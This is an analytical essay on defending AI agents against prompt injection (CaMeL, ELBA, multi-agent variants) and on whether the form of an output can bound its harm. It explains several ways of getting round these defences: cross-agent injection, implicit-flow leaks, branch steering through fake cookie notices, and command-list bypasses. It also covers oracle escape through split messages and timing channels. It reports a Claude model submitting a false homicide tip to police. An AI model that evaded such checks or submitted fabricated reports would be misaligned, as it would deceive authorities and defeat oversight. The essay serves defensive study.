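| Two models | Untrusted text never reaches the model with tools | Tasks that take new instructions from data | The software that passes values between them |
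| Program written first, as in CaMeL | Untrusted data cannot add steps, and policies can restrict where data goes | The same tasks, plus actions the policy blocks | Interpreter, tags and policies |
| Request deleted after use | The user's wording cannot influence the final answer | Answers that depend on that wording | The step that reads the request |

A fixed list of actions suits a shop's chatbot, which might only need to link to the customer's last order or to the password settings. Even if a customer pastes in a malicious request, the worst the chatbot can do is choose the wrong action from the list. But someone has to write every action in advance, so the model does little more than match requests to actions.

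Making the plan first allows more tasks but leaves more to check. If the user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to the boss, hostile text in a calendar entry can change the message but not the recipient. Even a plan that uses only the commands for finding and moving files can be unsafe, because an injection could make them move private files to a public network drive.

The pattern of using one model per document is close to Bernstein's single-source sandbox. To collect a month's invoices, the agent starts a separate model for each file and accepts only a yes or no answer from it. An attacker can get a malicious file sent to the accounts department, but could also get a file sent there by submitting a real invoice.

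### The cost in completed tasks

AgentDojo, a widely used test of prompt injection, has 97 ordinary tasks involving email, banking, Slack messages and travel. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of them, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack within its threat model succeeded. AI companies charge by the token, and CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

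Later tests showed a much larger drop in completed tasks once the policies were on. *Language-Based Agent Control* ran CaMeL with four 2026 models on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks. Depending on the model, CaMeL completed 13 to 17 tasks without policies and 4 to 6 with them. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that turning on the policies halved the number of banking tasks CaMeL completed.

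These results are hard to reconcile with the 77%. An agent that completed 5 of the 21 Slack tasks would need to complete about 92% of the rest, more than the undefended agent's average, to reach 77% overall. The tests used different models, and they may also have differed in their policies or in how they counted tasks where the agent stopped to ask for approval. For an agent with strict policies and nobody available to approve actions, the lower figures are probably the better estimate.

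CaMeL does worst on tasks where the agent must decide what to do next from what it has just read. *DRIFT* (2025) identified six such tasks in AgentDojo, and CaMeL completed none of them. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 60 open-ended tasks that require the agent to plan as it goes. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any model, and no attacks succeeded. Because CaMeL completed no tasks, the lack of successful attacks does not show that it can protect a working agent.

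The restrictions lower task completion less when the model is better, because a better model writes programs that handle more of what they encounter. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL without policies lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest.

*Language-Based Agent Control* introduces ELBA, a different design that lets a model keep using tools after it reads untrusted data, but with fewer permissions. With policies on, ELBA completed 8 to 10 of the 21 Slack tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL, though it took about three times as long to run. Every standard attack on either system failed even without policies, so these attacks couldn't show whether the policies worked. The researchers therefore forced ELBA's models to follow the injected instructions.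 Up to 42% of these attacks succeeded without policies, and none did with them. This is much stronger evidence than an ordinary benchmark score because it doesn't depend on how well the models resist injected instructions.

### Who writes the policy

*SPA* (2026) points out that in systems with detailed rules for each tool, security depends on people writing every rule correctly and leaving none out. *AutoDojo* did not run CaMeL on AgentDyn, because CaMeL would have needed extensive new policies for each group of tools.

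Using a general rule is one way to write less policy. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested a rule that lets an agent read any file but stops it from sending email once both untrusted and sensitive data have influenced the agent. The rule blocked the attack in all five trials, while instructing the model not to leak data failed in all five. Google's Chrome browser has a coarser restriction that limits which websites an agent may read or change.

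Another system, Progent, has a language model write the rules and update them during the task, which brings a model back into the TCB. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with a small open model, which also wrote the rules. Progent cut successful attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, but completed tasks fell from 45.2% to 27.1%. Attacks that tried to persuade the rule-writing model that a malicious action was routine succeeded 2.6% of the time. The researchers warned that these attacks may have been weak, since their milder wording probably also made the agent less likely to obey.

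### Failures at the boundaries

CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each one runs CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up a coordinator, a database agent and a messaging agent, and planted an instruction in the database to email the data to another address. They then asked the coordinator to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The coordinator's interpreter treated the summary as untrusted, but the coordinator included it in its request to the messaging agent, which became a confused deputy. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and added a step to email the data.

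The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately and keeps the tags on the data. They tested it on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with five models and no policies.

| Protection | Successful attacks, average of five models |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

The 0.2% is about nine successes in 4,745 attempts, and every success crossed between agents in this way. The benchmark's attacks rarely exploited this gap, but an attacker who knew about it could target it directly.

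The interpreter can also lose track of data within a single agent. Garby and colleagues describe a program that leaks whether a secret bank balance is above some threshold:

1. Two variables, A and B, start as true, and both are tagged public.
2. If the balance is above the threshold, the program sets A to false, and the interpreter tags A as secret.
3. If A is still true, the program sets B to false.
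4. If B is still true, the program sends an email to the attacker.

When the balance is high, the program skips the assignment in step 3, so the interpreter never tags B as secret. B is still true, and the email goes out. An attacker who controls only an incoming email cannot write such a program, because the privileged model never sees that email. But the privileged model might produce the pattern by accident. In a second leak, a loop outside the interpreter retried programs after the policy blocked them. Each block or success could reveal one bit of a secret, and nothing limited the number of retries.

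Garby and colleagues built a replacement and gave machine-checked proofs in Lean that its interpreter tracks such flows, except for what a program reveals by failing to finish. On the banking tasks, their agent completed about as many as CaMeL did without policies and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The proofs cover only how the interpreter handles data, so somebody still has to choose the right labels and rules.

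Restrictions in everyday products have failed in simpler ways. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, checks shell commands against a list of forbidden ones. According to *Language-Based Agent Control*, a fault in March 2026 caused Claude Code to check only the first command when an agent joined several together. Even a working list of this kind may not stop an agent from opening a forbidden file through a short Python program, because the check covers only the command that starts Python.

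### Agents that click

Some agents operate a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen and clicking. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to these agents. The privileged model cannot see the screen, so it has to plan for every window or pop-up that might appear. The programs it wrote averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. Given five attempts at each task, the system completed 57% of the tasks that an undefended agent based on Claude had managed, but only 28% on the first attempt.

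These programs are also vulnerable to an attack the researchers call *branch steering*. Many of them include a step that closes any cookie notice on a web page. An attacker can buy an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice, and when the quarantined model reports its location, the program clicks on it and opens the attacker's site. The attack works even though the program has no added steps and the interpreter runs it correctly. A policy can't easily forbid the click, because a click at a given point on the screen might close a notice or buy a car. The researchers used other models to check the quarantined model's reports, but some attacks still succeeded.

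### The model's own choices

The privileged model can still make bad decisions even when untrusted text cannot control it. If asked to remind Bob about a meeting, it might write a program that sends the reminder to everyone in the address book. Every recipient is trusted, so the policy allows it. The model might also write a stranger's address into the program itself. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) tags values that the privileged model writes directly as trusted, so a rule that considered only where an address came from would allow this one. The privileged model is therefore still trusted code for the requirement that the right people get the right message.

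Nikolaou and colleagues' system can catch some bad plans before they run. It turns each plan, written as a program, into a simplified model and checks every path through it against rules about the whole task, which CaMeL's checks on single actions cannot express. For example, a company's security team can require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network, and the system will reject any plan that could skip the approval. It also rejects some safe plans because the model simplifies loops, and it can't determine whether disconnecting the computer is a good idea.

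Restrictions can also prevent some of a model's accidental errors. When *Language-Based Agent Control* had agents compile lists of academic references, an ordinary agent got the authors, year or identifier wrong in 19 of 1,002 references. ELBA made no such errors in 925, because it required those details to come from search results rather than from the model. This works because a reference is correct if it matches the source, but the restriction does not affect whether the reader needed that reference.

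The same difficulty arises with any free text an agent produces. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers explicitly excluded attacks that only make a summary misleading. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes a later defence that checks agents' requests to websites and tools. It lists checking the meaning of free text inside an otherwise valid request as an open problem.

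## Whether the form of an AI output can bound its consequences

CaMeL can stop an agent from emailing a stranger, but an email to an approved colleague may still contain terrible advice, and the permitted-effects premise fails for such an email. If a checker could verify from an output's form that it would do no harm, people could accept an AI system's work without trusting the system or understanding the work.

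### The worst member of a class

*Approval by form* means accepting every output of some kind because even the worst output of that kind is acceptable. Let C be a class of outputs that a simple program can recognise, H(y) the greatest harm that output y could cause in its intended use, and h the most harm people are willing to risk. The class is safe by form if H(y) ≤ h for every y in C. A low average harm is not enough, because an untrusted producer may choose the worst output. People judge the whole class once, and the program then only checks that each output belongs to it.

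A shop's chatbot that can only pick from a fixed list of links meets this definition if its developers have examined every link. Bernstein's jpegtopnm sandbox meets it without anyone examining every possible output, because the sender of a picture could already choose any bitmap.

That argument rarely works for AI systems. The user of the picture decoder was content to let the sender control the whole picture, and relied on nothing else about it. Someone who asks a model whether two drugs interact doesn't know the answer and intends to act on it. They need the answer to be true, but an untrusted model determines what it is.

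Harm therefore depends on what people do after reading an output. Suppose a company has two acceptable suppliers whose prices will differ by £10,000 over a year, and it asks a model which will be cheaper. A wrong answer costs the company at most £10,000. If an engineer asks whether a damaged bridge can reopen, the answer is also a single bit, but a wrong one could kill people. The form of an answer is enough to make it safe only if people would accept every action that any answer of that form might lead them to take.

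### What a monitor can enforce

A program that only watches another program run cannot enforce some requirements. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell University, worked out which ones. He considered mechanisms that observe each step a program takes and stop the program before a step that would break the policy. These include reference monitors and firewalls, and the policy checks in CaMeL's interpreter work in much the same way.

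Such a monitor sees only one run of the program, and only the part that has happened so far, which restricts it in three ways:

- It has to judge each run separately, without knowing what the program would have done in other circumstances.
- If it would reject a run that ended at this point, it has to stop the program now, even if later steps would have put things right, because the program might never take them.
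- If it is ever going to reject a run, it has to do so after a finite number of steps.

Policies that fit all three restrictions are called *safety properties*, and each requires that some particular bad thing never happens. Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties.

One of his examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only needs to record whether the program has read a file. If it has, the monitor stops the program the next time it tries to send a message.

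Another example is a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can prevent the seller's program from doing anything except deliver the service, but it cannot make the program deliver, because the program can stop. Delivery might still come however long the customer has waited, so no finite run proves that the seller has cheated.

A monitor cannot enforce secrecy exactly, because whether a program leaks a secret depends on what it would have done if the secret had been different. This is why seL4's confidentiality proof compares two runs. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule that prevents leaks, such as the ban on sending after reading, but that rule also blocks harmless messages.

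Even some safety properties are unenforceable. Schneider considered the rule that nobody may wait longer than a set number of seconds for a resource. A monitor can't enforce this rule because stopping the program doesn't stop time from passing. Later researchers formalized the distinction between actions a monitor can prevent and those it can only observe. They also showed that a monitor able to insert or suppress actions, as well as halt the program, can enforce some policies that are not safety properties.

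Most of the consequences of an AI output occur after it is sent. Suppose a requirement says that no customer may lose their savings because of a chatbot's message. The loss would happen in the customer's bank account, perhaps weeks after the message went out, but a monitor enforcing the requirement observes only the message. The monitor also has to treat identical runs identically, so if an honest statement and a lie consist of the same words sent to the same address, it must allow both or block both.

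Designers can give the monitor more information, such as a database of drug interactions to check the model's answers against. The database and the people who maintain it then become part of the TCB for the requirement that the answers be correct.

Schneider also warned that a rule about sending messages works only if its definition of "send" covers every way of sending one, however obscure. An AI agent can persuade a person to send the message, a method that no list of system calls would include.

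### Six kinds of output

The gap between what a checker can establish and what people rely on varies greatly from one kind of output to another.

| Output | What a checker can establish | What harm remains |
|---|---|---|
| One bit answering a fixed question | The answer is yes or no | The answer is wrong and somebody acts on it |
| Proof of a stated theorem | The theorem follows from the axioms | The theorem does not mean what its readers think, or a true result helps an attacker |
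| Program proved to meet a specification | Every run meets the specification | Anything the specification leaves open, including leaks through timing |
| Patch to live software | The patch changes only certain files and passes the tests | A new flaw, or a change that breaks something users depend on |
| Web form submission | The site is allowed and every field has the right format | The contents are false and the recipient acts on them |
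| Written advice | Length, language, and the absence of links or forbidden words | Whatever the reader can be persuaded to do |

A proof comes closest to Bernstein's bitmap. The user chooses the theorem and relies on the proof only for its validity, which the checker decides. A company that wants to know whether a theorem is true can have the checker report only whether the proof is valid, then discard the proof, so that no employee reads anything else the model may have written in it. The remaining risks are soundness bugs in the checker, errors in the theorem's statement, and true results that are dangerous, such as one showing that a widely used cipher is easy to break.

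Proof-carrying code extends this to programs, but only for properties somebody has written down.

How much a checker must verify about a patch depends on where the patched code runs. A patch to a decoder inside a sandbox like Bernstein's cannot let senders read the user's files, whatever code it contains, because the sandbox would confine even a decoder written by an attacker. A patch to OpenSSH's monitor process has no such protection, and the one that introduced the regreSSHion flaw probably looked harmless and passed the usual tests. Developers can prove more about some patches, for instance that the new version behaves exactly like the old one except on malformed input. Being able to undo a patch also helps if it makes a server crash, but not if it has already let an attacker copy a key.

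### A false tip to the police

A case from July 2026 shows how an AI agent can submit a web form correctly and still cause harm. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), Anthropic had asked its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, had a form for tips. The model filled in the form with a false tip and submitted it.

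Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. It asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant, but left the name and contact fields empty. The page contained no description of the killer.

The model's instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms in general. A program that enforced the first four rules perfectly would still have allowed the model to submit the tip to the police, and a program cannot tell from a form whether submitting it would be destructive. Anthropic thought that the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. The police could not have known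 that from the tip and would have had to treat it like any other anonymous report.

The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. But Anthropic did not discover it until 28 September, 72 days later, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) treats submitting a sensitive form as one of four categories of unintended behaviour, and describes the known cases as having had minimal effect on the world. Fortune reports that, in a separate incident, one of the company's models submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

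A monitor can enforce a ban on all form submissions, which would have prevented the tip. But the ban would also stop agents from booking appointments or asking shops for refunds, which are among the reasons people want agents. A narrower rule could forbid agents to submit witness statements, since an agent that browses the web can't have witnessed events in a street. This rule is sensible, but the program enforcing it has to recognise which of the web's many forms ask for witness statements. Designers could instead maintain a list of approved forms and accept that the agent will be unable to use the rest.

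### Persuasion and the human reviewer

For written advice, the usual fallback is to let the reader judge. Experiments on persuasion suggest that readers judge poorly when a model is trying to convince them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again.

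The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a later experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

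The researchers also tested an output restriction, although they did so to find out why AI was more persuasive. The unrestricted systems wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly. When the researchers held a system to about 55 words and a delay of about 92 seconds, similar to the debaters' pace, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. The restriction reduced the checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12.

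Limits on form can weaken persuasion considerably, but they did not remove it. The restricted system tied with debaters who moved opinions by about 10 points, so it presumably had about the same effect. A designer would need much tighter limits to make the effect negligible, but a model held to a few words per reply could not give much useful advice.

Other results from the study count more directly against relying on the reader. The total number of claims in a conversation was a better predictor of its persuasiveness than the number of accurate claims. The share of claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied. Participants could in principle have looked everything up, but checking 37 claims at an assumed two minutes each would take over an hour, and the conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes.

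These experiments do not show that a model will mislead a person who simply asks it for help, because the researchers had instructed the models to persuade and the participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers. The AI systems' effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and Hackenburg and colleagues detected no effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the fundraising experiment. This fading is reassuring for opinions that people revisit, but less so when the reader makes one irreversible decision straight after the conversation, such as approving an agent's request to transfer money.

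### Restricted oracles

Researchers proposed limiting AI systems to answering questions long before capable systems existed. Such a system, called an *oracle*, can affect the world only through its answers. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a 2012 argument by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that isolating a system in this way does little to guarantee safety if its aims conflict with those of its users.

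Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, accepted this and looked for designs that would be safe anyway. Their worst-case assumptions were that the oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent, that it wants to escape its confinement, and that at least one message would cause people to let it out.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's *low-bandwidth oracle* may choose only from a list of permitted answers, none of which could lead to its escape. If users want more varied answers, they can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter messages. Both restrictions limit the form of an answer to meet one requirement, that the oracle stays confined. They don't make the answers correct, which Armstrong and O'Rourke tried to achieve by rewarding the oracle after the outcome is known.

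The limit applies to a single answer, so a pair of answers from L can be unsafe even if every answer in L is safe. In one of their examples, users are confident that any 5-bit message is safe but want to choose among 1,024 possibilities, which takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. This method is safe if they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second, but if they can judge the halves only together, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message.

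One yes-or-no answer allows two possible messages, but a thousand answers allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. That is enough for a text of 125 characters at eight bits each, or for three 256-bit encryption keys. The timing of answers can convey more information, as with covert channels in shared computers. If an observer could tell apart 1,000 different delays before an answer, each answer would carry about 11 bits. A monitor can remove the timing channel by releasing answers at fixed times.

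Individually harmless actions can also add up to harm without any hidden message. If a bank lets a model approve loans that could each lose at most £1,000, a thousand bad approvals could lose £1 million. A cap on the total is a safety property, so a monitor can enforce it by keeping a running total. But the users have to decide what the cap should be and when, if ever, the running total resets. If it resets every night, a patient attacker can spread an attack over several days.

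Armstrong and O'Rourke wanted to prevent such combinations by giving the oracle *episodic* rewards, so that it optimizes only the reward for its next answer and gains nothing from a plan that takes several. This helps if training produces a system with that objective. A few lines of code can check a message's length, but nobody can confirm the oracle's objective by looking at its answers, so the objective becomes part of the TCB.

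### Answers that nobody reads

Their other design, the *counterfactual oracle*, leaves the form of the answers unrestricted and relies entirely on motivation. It works as follows:

1. Users ask for a quantity F that a machine will later be able to measure, such as a company's profit.
2. The oracle gives an answer, o.
3. In a small, random share of cases, called *erasure events*, nobody sees the answer. An automatic system waits for the true value and gives the oracle a score, for example −(F − o)².
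4. In all other cases, the oracle gets no reward and is shut down, and only then do people read the answer.

The oracle gets no reward when people read its answer, so manipulating them can't raise its score. Its expected score is highest when o = E(F | erasure), the average value of F if nobody sees the prediction.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network and 26 fictional companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became the sum of 70% of what it would otherwise have been and 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6, and was predicted to earn 6, therefore earned 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when nobody read its predictions, but remained wrong when people did.

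An oracle rewarded for being right when people read its answers would instead predict 10.5 for the same company, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The forecast would come true because the oracle had made it, and a checker that compared predictions with outcomes would detect no error.

The counterfactual oracle's error is sometimes an advantage. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false because somebody acted on them. It also describes a variant in which erasure events happen only in the imagined world the oracle uses for planning.

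The design's main weakness is that few requests for advice meet its conditions. If doctors ask whether a treatment will work, somebody has to give the treatment anyway in an erasure event and let the machine record the result. The automatic scoring system must also resist manipulation. After an erasure, the users must not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first might expect them to read the second one's answer.

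### Proofs about the world

A more ambitious proposal is to prove that an AI system's outputs will have acceptable consequences. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro (2023) argued in *Provably safe systems* that proof is the only reliable way to control systems much more intelligent than people, because even such a system cannot prove a false statement. Their proposal resembles proof-carrying code, except that an AI system supplies the programs and proofs, and the proofs also cover hardware and the physical world.

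In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Jeannette Wing (who had helped develop the attack surface measure) and colleagues set out a general framework. It has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a checkable certificate that the outputs satisfy the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be probabilistic, for instance that the chance of serious harm is at most one in a million.

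Such a certificate might cover a self-driving car that moves at v metres a second, takes t seconds to react and brakes at b metres per second squared. The car stops within vt + v²/2b metres. At 20 metres a second (72 km/h), with t = 0.5 and b = 8, that is 10 + 25 = 35 metres. A verifier can therefore certify that the car never hits a stationary obstacle that its sensors detect at least 35 metres away. On ice, b might be only 1, and the car would need 210 metres. The proof would still be valid, because it assumes that b = 8, but the car would hit an obstacle that it detected 35 metres away.

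In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) objected that proofs are about symbols, which may not match the world. The most feared threats, such as engineered diseases, involve biology and human behaviour, which nobody can model in nearly enough detail. Even a good model would need accurate measurements of the initial conditions. Dickson also doubted that strangers could rely on a physical device's certificate without inspecting the device, because someone may have altered it since it was certified.

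Defenders of the approach reply that a model can be useful without being complete. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, made a similar argument in a 2025 essay answering critics and stressed applications with limited scope. Engineers can also choose pessimistic assumptions. If the car's designers assume ice everywhere, the 35-metre guarantee holds at any speed up to about 7.9 metres a second (28 km/h). This is sound engineering, but it makes the car much less useful and works only if the designers anticipate ice.

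The accuracy of the model soon matters more than the quality of the proof. Suppose a certificate limits the chance of harm to one in a million if the model is right, and there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters. The overall chance of harm could then be as high as about 1%, and a better proof would hardly lower it. To learn whether the 1% should be 0.1%, engineers have to run experiments and study past failures, as they would without a proof.

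The British research agency ARIA backed the idea with a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led. Proofs have since become far easier to produce, as the AI-written ones about Signal and open-source libraries show, so objections about the labour involved are now much weaker. This does less to answer Dickson, because those proofs are about programs. A programming language can define exactly what each instruction does, but no such definition exists for an epidemic or for the reader of an email.

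The approach is therefore most promising where an AI output takes effect through a machine that engineers already model well and can monitor, such as a valve with a known maximum flow. For written advice, the world model would have to include the reader. Hackenburg and colleagues could only show that the number of claims in a conversation predicts its average effect on a large group of people, which falls short of proving what any one person will do next.
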